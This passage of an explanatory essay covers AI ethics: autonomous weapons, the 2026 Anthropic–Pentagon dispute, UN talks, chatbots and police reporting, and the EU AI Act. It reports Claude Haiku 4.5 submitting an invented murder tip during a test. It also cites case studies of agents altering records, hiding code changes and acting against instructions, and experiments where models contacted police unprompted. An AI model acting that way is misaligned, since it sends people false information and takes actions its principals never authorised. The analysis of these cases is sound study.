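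The benefit to an army's own soldiers is more certain, because soldiers kept off the battlefield can't be shot there. The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that armies have a duty to use uninhabited aircraft. One could extend the argument to autonomous weapons, since it seems wrong to send people into danger when a machine could go instead. But a remotely piloted drone already keeps its pilot out of danger, so autonomy adds protection mainly when remote control fails. According to Madock's summary, Robert Sparrow thinks this will happen often, because combat will become too fast for human oversight and enemies will attack the communication links.

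Some writers object that soldiers may injure one another only while both sides are at risk. That would also make it wrong for a gunner to shell the enemy from beyond its range, which few people believe. Protecting soldiers by endangering civilians is a more serious problem. Suppose an autonomous weapon would save the lives of 50 soldiers but kill ten more civilians than those soldiers would have killed. Fewer people would die with the weapon, but soldiers in combat are legitimate targets under the laws of war and civilians aren't, so the civilians can reasonably object to being endangered to protect soldiers.

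### A fair distribution of risk

Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons starting from just war theory, the tradition of thought about when people may fight and whom they may kill. This tradition does not allow an army to kill some innocent people simply because more would survive overall, so their defense does not rely on the total number of deaths. In this tradition, enemy soldiers are not wronged by being attacked, but civilians are.

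Simpson and Müller compare a robot to a bridge. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather, and a once-in-300-years flood may still destroy it. If the money needed to make it stronger could do more good elsewhere, nobody is to blame for the deaths. They call the reliability that morality or law requires the tolerance level. A robot might, for example, attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If the tolerance level for weapons is strict, meaning that no failure is acceptable, somebody is to blame for each of those civilian deaths. If it isn't strict, some of the deaths may infringe the victims' rights without violating them.

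The case for a strict level is that civilians never agreed to the risk and seem to gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller imagine a version of *The Wind in the Willows* where only Toads own cars, so Rats, Moles and Badgers can be run over but never get to drive. They borrow two policies from the philosopher James Lenman and add two of their own to work out whether civilians are in the same position. All four policies apply to a population of 20 million people, each of whom would otherwise have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying.

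| Policy | Each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that the rest can be safer. Lenman's principle rules this out because it requires anyone who imposes a risk to take precautions for the sake of each person affected and to be able to justify the result to each of them. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Everyone could accept it if the more equal H wasn't available.

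According to Simpson and Müller, autonomous weapons can resemble G. The army's own soldiers are like the 10 million people whose risk disappears, and enemy civilians are like the 10 million whose risk falls. The analogy holds only if we compare the weapons with the human army that would otherwise be fighting there, not with peacetime. Similarly, a dam could burst and drown the villagers below it, but they are still better off if the river used to flood more often than the dam is likely to fail.

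They set two conditions. The weapons must put civilians at less risk than an all-human army would, and the risk must be as low as is technologically feasible. By setting the first condition, they reject some military ethicists' view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. This condition would forbid the weapon in the earlier example, which saved 50 soldiers but killed ten more civilians. In Arkin's total, by contrast, the soldiers saved could outweigh the additional civilians killed.

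Simpson and Müller think some weapons could meet both conditions, most easily in the air, underwater or on nearly empty land. Robots might also patrol a border and attack only tanks and artillery, which have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. Their more doubtful example is a robot that hunts the pick-up trucks with mounted guns that Islamic State used in Syria. Suppose a human army would kill 50 of a district's 100,000 civilians and the robots would kill only 20, but 15 of those 20 would be among the 5,000 people who drive ordinary pick-ups. The human army would probably have killed two or three of those drivers, so their risk rises about sixfold. The average risk falls, but for the drivers this is policy F. Lenman's principle therefore seems to require the risk to fall for each group of civilians, not only on average. Waymo's published figures pass a similar test for each type of road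 user, but no army has published comparable figures.

Even a weapon that met both conditions might make wars more common, because a government that risks none of its own soldiers has less reason to avoid fighting. If the weapons halved the danger to civilians in each war but led to three wars instead of one, the total danger to civilians would rise by half. Simpson and Müller take this worry seriously and don't claim to have shown that autonomous weapons are acceptable all things considered. They sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban", and want governments to test and license such weapons as they do drugs.

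### Objections that don't depend on the number of deaths

Other critics would object even if the weapons killed fewer people. One way to test such an objection is to ask whether it would also forbid driverless cars, which can kill people too. If it would, the objection is too broad unless critics can explain what is special about weapons.

Strawser, who defended remotely piloted aircraft, rejects autonomous weapons. He, Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins give two arguments against them, which Madock summarises. The first is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a list of rules, and machines can only follow rules. This argument was more persuasive when they published it in 2015 than it is now, because large language models learn from examples instead of following a written moral code. These models may still judge badly in war, but finding out would require testing them.

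The second argument is that a machine can't act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a soldier who fights in a just war and obeys all the rules of war, but kills because he hates the enemy's race. Another soldier also obeys the rules but feels nothing about killing. The three philosophers think it would be wrong to deploy either man, and that an autonomous weapon is like the second.

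Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car doesn't act for moral reasons. It brakes for a child without caring about her, and few people would ban it for that. Purves and his colleagues could reply that a car's job is transport and it rarely has to choose who dies, whereas a weapon's job is to choose whom to kill. That would explain why motives matter more for weapons than for cars, but not why they matter more than civilian lives. Suppose a commander must choose between two guards for a river crossing, a racist who will certainly obey the rules and a decent but nervous recruit who will probably shoot two civilians by mistake. The people who use the crossing have good reason to prefer the racist. In real life, people object to such a guard largely because they expect his hatred to make him break the rules eventually, and a machine has no hatred.

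Reasons can also matter for judging an attack afterwards. Eggert describes an autonomous weapon that destroys an arms factory and kills civilians nearby. The attack may have been justified if the weapon was aiming at the factory and calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, but the deaths were not justified if it malfunctioned and hit the factory by chance. Investigators can't tell which happened unless the weapon keeps a record they can interpret. This is an argument for requiring such records, as one might for cars, and against using weapons that can't provide them.

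Eggert's own objection is that machines lack moral receptiveness, which includes caring about getting a moral decision right. She argues that people owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can want to do the right thing. A society wouldn't appoint psychopaths as criminal judges, she says, even though some might give correct sentences. She treats this lack as one reason against delegating such decisions to machines.

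Eggert's objection does not rule out self-driving cars, because most driving involves staying in lane and not hitting things, which requires little moral judgement. A weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea needs even less. But a weapon in a town may have to decide whether a man raising his arms is surrendering, or whether destroying an ammunition truck is worth the lives of three people standing next to it. Engineers have no agreed answer to the second question to test the machine against, so it is hard to dismiss the objection by pointing to a good test score. The objection is weaker when applied to recognising surrender, because people can usually agree afterwards whether the machine was right.

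Many critics say that killing by machine violates human dignity, which limits what others may do to a person even for a good cause. Haiden cites the German constitutional court's ruling that the armed forces could not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to protect people on the ground, because doing so would use the passengers as a means. On weapons, the human rights lawyer Christof Heyns argued that a death is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether that particular killing is necessary. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz object that an autonomous weapon turns its target into something "statistically determined, processed, and rendered actionable".

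Haiden thinks these critics are really troubled by the machine's lack of consciousness. A sophisticated weapon might try hard to spare lives, but it could not feel the seriousness of taking one. If that alone violates dignity, then driverless cars may violate it too. A pedestrian is also just a pattern in the car's sensor data, and Haiden accepts that the problem arises wherever non-conscious systems have the power to kill. A critic who accepts driverless cars could say that the violation is deliberately selecting someone to die. That is more plausible, but then the machine's lack of consciousness can't be the whole explanation. The critic still has to explain what moral difference it makes to a deliberate killing that a human could lawfully have carried out.

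One answer is that people can plead with a human. Sparrow gives the example of a weapon that bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Haiden replies that engineers could build weapons that stop when people throw down their arms, and that surrendering to one might be safer than surrendering to soldiers who may torture their prisoners. This would be a good reply if the weapons recognised surrender reliably. A weapon that couldn't do so would be unacceptable for ordinary reasons that don't depend on dignity.

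Another answer is that sending a machine expresses contempt for the enemy. Haiden compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. Sparrow argues that respect depends partly on shared social understandings, and that widespread disgust at these weapons shows that people find them disrespectful. Simpson and Müller reply that such understandings change. Few people now consider artillery more insulting than a bayonet, though it lets soldiers kill people they never see. Simpson and Müller expect people to get used to robots too, as they did to self-checkout machines. But people don't accept every weapon they get used to. Anti-personnel mines had been familiar for decades when many countries agreed to ban them in 1997. The main complaint, however, was that mines harmed civilians, not that they were disrespectful.

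Shany and Shereshevsky give a version of the dignity objection that clearly distinguishes weapons from cars. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy soldiers but rarely require them to. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights, saw that he was bathing or otherwise defenceless, and did not shoot. Suppose that human soldiers would fire at 80 of 100 lawful targets and spare the other 20 out of pity, doubt or for no clear reason. An autonomous weapon programmed to attack every lawful target would kill all 100 without breaking the laws of war. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that, besides the 20 lives, both sides would lose the hope that someone might choose differently. This objection does not apply to cars, because drivers have no comparable permission to kill that they could choose not to use.

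An army could avoid the extra deaths by programming its weapons to spare anyone who is unarmed or asleep. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that such weapons would weaken their argument, though they see little sign of plans to build them. The loss of choice is harder to fix, but long-range weapons already involve much of it, because once a gunner has fired a shell, nobody can spare the person it lands on. Shany and Shereshevsky don't ask for an absolute ban, and concede that a very large reduction in suffering could outweigh their concerns.

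Madock tries to refute the objections about reasons and respect together by imagining an ideal war. Countries agree to settle a dispute by sending only machines to fight in an area without civilians, and to accept the result. All the soldiers stay at home and nobody dies. Such a war must be permissible, Madock argues, since death and suffering are what make war wrong. Yet the machines would still be unable to act for the right reasons or to show respect, so a theory that forbids autonomous weapons for lacking those abilities would forbid this war too. Madock concludes that such theories have misidentified what is wrong with the weapons. (He accepts that the responsibility gap would remain, but thinks it a small price for saving so many lives.)

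The argument works against the claim that deploying an autonomous weapon is always wrong. It does little to defend a machine that kills people, because critics can say that respect and right reasons are owed to human targets, and the ideal war has no human targets. Madock doesn't recommend deploying the weapons and wants critics to look harder for what is wrong with them.

None of these objections seems strong enough to justify letting many more civilians die. But they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to let machines select people as targets, and the evidence to meet it doesn't exist yet. The objections carry little weight against a gun that shoots down missiles, since it doesn't target people.

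### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic's refusal to allow its Claude language models to be used in such weapons led to a dispute with the American government. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It had loosened its usual terms for national security work, but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans.

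Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered that Claude be removed within 180 days.

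Anthropic's stated reason for its limit on weapons was that current models are not reliable enough to run them. That is different from saying that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. It is closer to saying that they would fail Simpson and Müller's first condition today, and a company that believes this could drop the limit if better models passed the right tests. Someone who thinks death by machine violates dignity could not. (The limit on surveillance can't rest on reliability in the same way, since a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective.)

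Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", even in its most sensitive work. Supporters of this position can argue that legislators and courts should decide what an army may do, and that voters can't remove the head of a software company. But a government's right to decide doesn't oblige every company to sell to it, and a particular model may not be able to perform a lawful use safely. According to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, government lawyers argued at a hearing in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust Anthropic, but if it is true, it is also a reason to doubt that the department could check whether a model was fit to choose targets.

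The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising the government and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model. As evidence, she noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

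On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude could prove unreliable in military use because of its built-in limits and the two sides' unresolved contract dispute, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The court used "unreliable" in a different sense from Anthropic, which feared that a model might attack the wrong people. The Pentagon feared that it might refuse or be withheld when soldiers needed it. A model could be unreliable in both ways, and making it more obedient would not make it better at identifying targets. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" counted as this kind of risk under the law.

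Neither ruling settled whether autonomous weapons are acceptable or whether Claude is good enough to operate one. Lin's decision remained in effect after the appeal, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes the official Emil Michael as saying that the company was still designated a risk for the department and its contractors. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which had reached its own agreement within hours of the government's first action against Anthropic.

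### The UN talks

What "all lawful purposes" permits depends on the law, and no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general laws of war apply to them, including the rules against targeting civilians and against attacks expected to cause civilians excessive harm. Countries have spent more than ten years discussing whether to add rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus.

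In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, a first step towards possible treaty negotiations, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But at a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November, members could not agree to start negotiating a binding treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the weapons. Mills reports that Israel was also opposed. Under the consensus rule, a few objectors could block negotiations, even though the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. According to its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 163 states had backed a General Assembly resolution on the subject.

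Nations at the UN talks told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it will be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) calls the agreement watered down. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called it a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of war beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

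That phrase could mean that a person must approve every attack, or only that a person must choose the area, the time and the kinds of target before switching the weapon on. The first requirement would satisfy most critics who care about dignity, but autonomous weapons would lose their advantage when an enemy jams the radio link. The second would allow Simpson and Müller's border patrol. A binding protocol would have to specify which one applies, and it would change the law only for the countries that joined.

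## General-purpose AI models and the decision to alert the police

Anthropic and the Pentagon could argue over whether Claude should run weapons because the Pentagon had asked for that freedom. Other uses of a general-purpose model arise without anyone proposing them. A county that wants a bail score picks one, writes a table of recommendations and can test the results, but nobody picks a chatbot to decide which of its users the police should visit. The decision arises because people tell chatbots about their debts, their homework and their love lives, and a few will also say that they want to hurt somebody. The model, or the company behind it, then has to choose how to respond, even if it chooses to carry on as normal.

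### An invented murder tip

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area. The website gave no description of the killer, and the model had seen nobody. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carried them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit filling in forms.

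The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it, and confirmed that it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The police were still angry, saying in a statement that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators", and they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

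Most of that delay passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. It discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October (8 October according to Anthropic's own report). The nine days are defensible if the company was checking its facts, but the 72 days are harder to defend, because nobody at Anthropic knew in that time that its model had contacted a police force about a murder during a test. The police would probably never have found out by themselves. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent checks.

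Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended action that had "minimal real-world impact". That describes the harm fairly, but anyone who claimed to know something about the case owed the police and the victim's family honesty. The outcome also depended on a spam filter. If the tip had looked more convincing and described a neighbour, detectives might have questioned an innocent person.

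Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If so, its mistake was failing to notice that a form about a real murder is a bad place for example content, rather than misjudging whether somebody was dangerous. The people who wrote its instructions hadn't thought of this either, understandably, because nobody can list everything a random webpage might ask for. Cave and colleagues would see this as a setting where a machine needs some ethical reasoning of its own.

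But Anthropic chose a cruder solution, turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. A model that can't reach the police can't send them a false tip, however poor its judgement. The company gave up little, because many tests can run on copies of websites. The choice is harder for a chatbot with millions of users, because cutting it off from the police could also stop a true warning from reaching them.

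### A ban before a school shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had reportedly banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in 2025 without telling the police. MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) says that the company faces multiple lawsuits and that ChatGPT reportedly gave the shooter tips on avoiding another ban. If so, the first ban did not end the shooter's use of the chatbot.

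Much of what the public knows about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT comes from the journalist Mark Follman. His article *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (2026) quotes the chatbot as saying, "Just be clever about it." Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) relays allegations that ChatGPT advised the shooter on weapon accessories and joined in graphic violent fantasies in the months before the attack. The province's attorney general said she was shocked, but the Winnipeg Free Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that the original article doesn't describe its sources. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the federal government said the report raised "serious questions"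 about OpenAI, and Follman was still waiting for the company's answers.

These reports support two different complaints: that ChatGPT helped someone prepare for an attack, and that OpenAI knew enough to warn the police but did not. If the allegations are true, the first complaint is morally stronger, because duties not to harm are usually more demanding than duties to aid. It is also easier to act on, because refusing to help plan a shooting doesn't involve accusing anyone. Refusing a novelist by mistake wastes an hour of the novelist's time, which is a much less serious wrong than reporting the novelist to the police by mistake.

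The second complaint depends on what OpenAI's staff saw in 2025. A company may ban a user for much less than planning a murder, because a wrongly banned user loses only an account. But a ban does not protect the people a dangerous user might attack, so if staff who had read the conversations believed that the user might really hurt someone, closing the account solved only the company's problem.

The case looks easier in hindsight than it was. After the attack, everyone knows which account mattered and who the victims were, but no one can identify the people whom a more suspicious policy would have wrongly reported. Judging the policy fairly requires counting both groups as if no one in either had been identified yet.

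### Rare threats and false accusations

Suppose one user in a million is planning an attack in a given year, and detection software flags 99.9% of these people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In a service with 100 million users, the software will flag about 100 attackers and 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

The problem is the low base rate. Reoffending was common among the defendants whom COMPAS scored, so its false alarms couldn't vastly outnumber its correct warnings. When only one user in a million is guilty, even a tiny error rate among the innocent can produce more false flags than there are guilty users. For half the flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million, a thousand times fewer than in the example. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because software that never flagged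 anybody would classify 999,999 of every million users correctly.

The company could have staff read each flagged conversation before anyone calls the police. Suppose the staff clear 99% of the innocent users, because they can see that one is writing a crime novel and another is quoting a song, but also clear 10% of the attackers.

| | Attackers | Innocent users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
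| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the software | about 100 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Still suspected after staff review | about 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |

One report in 12 would now be correct. Many people would think a one-in-12 chance of a planned massacre justifies a careful police visit, but few would say the same of a one-in-1,000 chance.

Suppose that police stop an attack in one of every ten cases where the report is true, and that each attack would have killed five people. Reporting every flag would then save 50 lives, but 2,000 innocent people would be reported for each life saved. Reporting only the cases that staff still suspect would save 45 lives, with about 22 innocent people reported for each.

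A police visit can also kill. Suppose officers arrive armed, expecting a gunman, and one in 10,000 visits to innocent people ends in a death. Reporting every flag would then save 50 lives but kill ten people, so anyone who thinks causing a death is more than five times as bad as failing to prevent one would reject this policy. Staff review lowers the expected number of deaths from police visits to 0.1 and raises the ratio of lives saved to people killed from 5 to 450. Even someone who only counts lives should prefer the review, since it saves about 45 lives on balance instead of 40.

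The review is also cheap. Checking 100,000 conversations at ten minutes each takes about 16,700 hours, roughly a year's work for ten people. A company with 100 million users could afford many times that, so it would have no better excuse for accusing people without checking than the Australian welfare department had. Users lose some privacy when a stranger reads their messages, but much less than when the police come to their door.

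These figures are all invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If one user in 10,000 were planning an attack, the same software would be right about one flag in 11 before human review. Real software may also be much less than 99.9% accurate, especially because people lie to chatbots, joke with them and write fiction with them. The example still shows that a company can't defend automatic reports by pointing to a high accuracy figure and the horror of a single shooting.

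The false alarms wouldn't affect users at random either. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts about hurting their own families, which horrify them and they don't act on. They may describe those thoughts to a chatbot because they are ashamed to tell anyone else. Software that looks for violent language would flag them far more often than most users, so a policy that made the public slightly safer on average could be hard to justify to them. If they learned about the policy, they might also stop asking for help, as might some dangerous people whom somebody could have talked out of violence.

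### What tests of moral competence measure

A model that understood people well enough would make fewer of these mistakes, and might tell the novelist from the gunman without help. Researchers have published many tests of moral judgement in language models, but most measure an easier skill.

*Beyond Verdicts*, a paper by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI artificial intelligence conference, surveys 69 papers that evaluated models' moral competence between 2020 and 2025. They searched academic databases, then followed citations backwards and forwards until six rounds had turned up nothing more. They sorted the papers by the cases given to the models, the behaviour examined and the scoring method.

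| What the papers did | Papers | Share of the 69 |
|---|---|---|
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared the model's judgements with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Asked the model to justify its judgement | 33 | 48% |
| Tested whether it could pick out and weigh the morally relevant facts | 23 | 33% |
| Used cases found in the real world | 14 | 20% |
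| Tested whether it knew when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |
| Gave it raw information instead of a prepared case | 1 | 1% |

The last row matters most for a model that might alert the police. In nearly every test, whoever wrote the case has already picked out the facts that matter, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging. A packaged version of the Tumbler Ridge problem might read, "A user says he will shoot his classmates on Monday. Should the assistant warn someone?" A real user might spend six months asking about chemistry homework, video games, a breakup, gun laws and a short story with a shooting in it. Someone has to notice that there is a moral question before trying to answer it. The false tip in Philadelphia was a failure to notice, and a model that scores perfectly on packaged dilemmas could make the same mistake.

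Being able to ask for more information matters almost as much. A sensible person who heard a friend say something alarming would ask what they meant before calling anyone. Only three of the papers tested for anything like this, probably because the model can reply only once in most of the tests.

Scoring is another weakness. Three-quarters of the papers scored models against a reference answer, often collected from people recruited online. This is fine for easy cases, but reasonable people disagree about how sure one should be before reporting somebody, so a model that departs from the majority hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Only ten papers assessed whether a model's judgement was reasonable, regardless of the reference answer.

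The survey counts kinds of test and doesn't measure how well any model does in a noisy, realistic case. Models may handle such cases better than anyone has shown. The searches also ended in July 2025, so the survey doesn't cover tests of the far more capable models of late 2026. But better scores wouldn't remove a further reason for caution. Snoswell and colleagues argue that models understand morality far better than they act on it, and that a model's grasp of a moral concept doesn't predict whether it will act accordingly. A model might answer correctly in a test that nobody should send police false information, then send some itself while working through a list of webpages.

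Observing what models do when they have tools and a job is more informative. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and coaching a human to act for them. In some cases, the model acted on its own motivation against a user's instructions. Researchers chose these cases because something went wrong, so the cases don't show how often models misbehave. They do show that a model acting on its own idea of what is right may deceive the people it works for.

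### Who should make the report?

One reason to let a model contact the police itself is that a user may announce a plan when no employee is reading, such as at three in the morning, an hour before carrying it out. This looks like one of Formosa and Ryan's cases in which asking a human would take too long. People also expect some professionals to speak up. If a patient tells a therapist the name of a person he intends to kill, most of us would want the therapist to warn somebody, even if that meant breaking a confidence.

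A therapist, however, has usually met the patient, knows something of their history and can phone a colleague for advice. A chatbot may have only the text someone typed. It often can't tell whether the user is an adult or a child, or whether the evidence it is shown is real. Anyone with a grudge could exploit this by showing a model forged messages that make an ex-partner or a rival look like a murderer. And a model's mistakes, unlike one therapist's, would repeat across millions of conversations.

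O'Reilly's *whistle blowing models* reports that in Anthropic's experiments, its models tried to contact the police or take other action when asked to do something that might be illegal. The essay's author knew of no case outside research at the time. BGR reports a warning, apparently from Anthropic, that such whistleblowing could be appropriate in theory but could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. The warning advised caution with instructions that encourage models to act boldly in ethically sensitive situations.

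In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) gives a more general argument for restraint. He distinguishes a morally aligned AI, which follows plausible moral rules, from a safe one, which doesn't unduly harm or endanger people, and argues that safety should take priority when the two conflict and the possible harm is catastrophic. One of his reasons is that we could rarely be sure an AI was acting on the right morality. We would need to be confident that its rules were correct, that training had instilled them, that it could apply them to particular cases, and that it could approximate the answer when it couldn't apply them directly. If these four conditions were independent and we were 90% confident of each, we should be only about 66% confident that all four held.

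That argument applies to decisions about alerting the police as well as to global catastrophes. D'Alessandro also argues that safety measures are usually reversible and extreme harms often aren't. This reason applies less well to the police, because if a model doesn't report a real threat, any resulting deaths are irreversible too. He doesn't claim that safety always comes first, and his case is explicitly about catastrophes, so it gives only limited support to silence about an ordinary murder.

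A more modest rule would limit models to conventional conduct, roughly what people would expect of an assistant in that role. A model following it would refuse to help with violence, tell the user plainly that it was concerned and suggest where to get help, but it wouldn't contact outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, takes this position. Under it, Claude should strongly prefer conventional, expected behaviour and, for now, rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic's reasons are that Claude's judgement isn't good enough yet, that mistakes could do serious harm and that society has no established way of handling such reports. All of these could change, so the rule applies to present models and leaves open whether later ones should ever alert the police on their own.

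Sooner or later, a model that follows the rule will not alert the police about a user who then kills someone, and a model that could alert them would have saved the victim. But the rule only governs what the model does by itself, so the company can still use software to look for threats and have people decide what to do about them. Those people can ask questions, consult the police informally and be held responsible for the result. Whether they can respond to an emergency at three in the morning then depends on whether the company is willing to pay for a night shift.

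By August 2025, OpenAI had described such an arrangement in a post called *Helping people when they need it most*. Trained staff would review conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to harm others, and could refer a case to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Requiring an imminent threat makes sense if a report will send armed officers to someone's home, but less sense if a social worker could visit instead, because a threat that is months away leaves time for a slower and gentler check. The user in Tumbler Ridge lost an account the year before attacking. A rule that covers only imminent threats could exclude the cases where a mistaken report would do the least damage.

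People may also decide badly when the decision is left to them. Like Kentucky's judges, a company is more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent an attack than for reporting people who posed no threat. It will therefore be tempted to report too many people, especially after a scandal, and the police may respond by ignoring most of its reports. Companies could counter this by publishing how many users they report and how many of those reports the police find to be groundless. Outsiders could also use those figures in place of the invented numbers above.

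## The European AI Act: a law that sorts AI by area of use

OpenAI largely wrote its own rules for deciding when to report a user to the police, but for many other uses of AI, the European Union (EU) has written rules that apply to both companies and public bodies. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the new text.

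The Act regulates AI mainly by its use, so the same technology can face very different rules. Article 5(1)(f) bans employers from using emotion-recognition software on their staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use such software to judge whether a suspect is telling the truth if other laws allow it, but the Act classes this use as high-risk, which makes it legal only under strict conditions. Software that monitors police officers for fatigue is neither banned nor high-risk, according to *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The examples could still change, because the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) went out for comment before the final version.

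### Bans, high-risk uses and exemptions

Article 5 bans the uses that lawmakers found unacceptable, including manipulating people in ways likely to cause significant harm, scraping photos from the internet to build face databases, and some kinds of social scoring. Article 5(1)(d) bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a product regulated by EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III (reproduced in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

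Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow clerical task or prepares material for somebody else's assessment. Software that translates a welfare application would qualify. But under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Providers (the companies or agencies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) decide for themselves whether the system is exempt, though Article 6(4) requires them to document their reasons and register it.

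A system can also be high-risk even though a person makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition and advises the call-taker. This program closely resembles Corti, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought needed only to be safe. A program that only transcribes the call isn't high-risk.

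Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties under Articles 51 to 55, which have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). Article 53 requires them to document each model, inform companies that build on it and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. The most capable models are classed as posing "systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, makers of these models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

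### Bail scores, welfare checks, cars and chatbots

Most of the systems in the earlier cases operate outside the EU. The table shows how the Act would treat similar ones there.

| System | Provision | Treatment | Unclear point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail score | Annex III, point 6(d) | High-risk | Whether a simple points table is AI |
| Welfare eligibility or fraud check | Annex III, point 5(a) | High-risk | Whether a fixed formula is AI |
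| Medical device | Article 6(1) and Annex I, Section A | High-risk if it needs outside assessment | Whether ranking software is a device |
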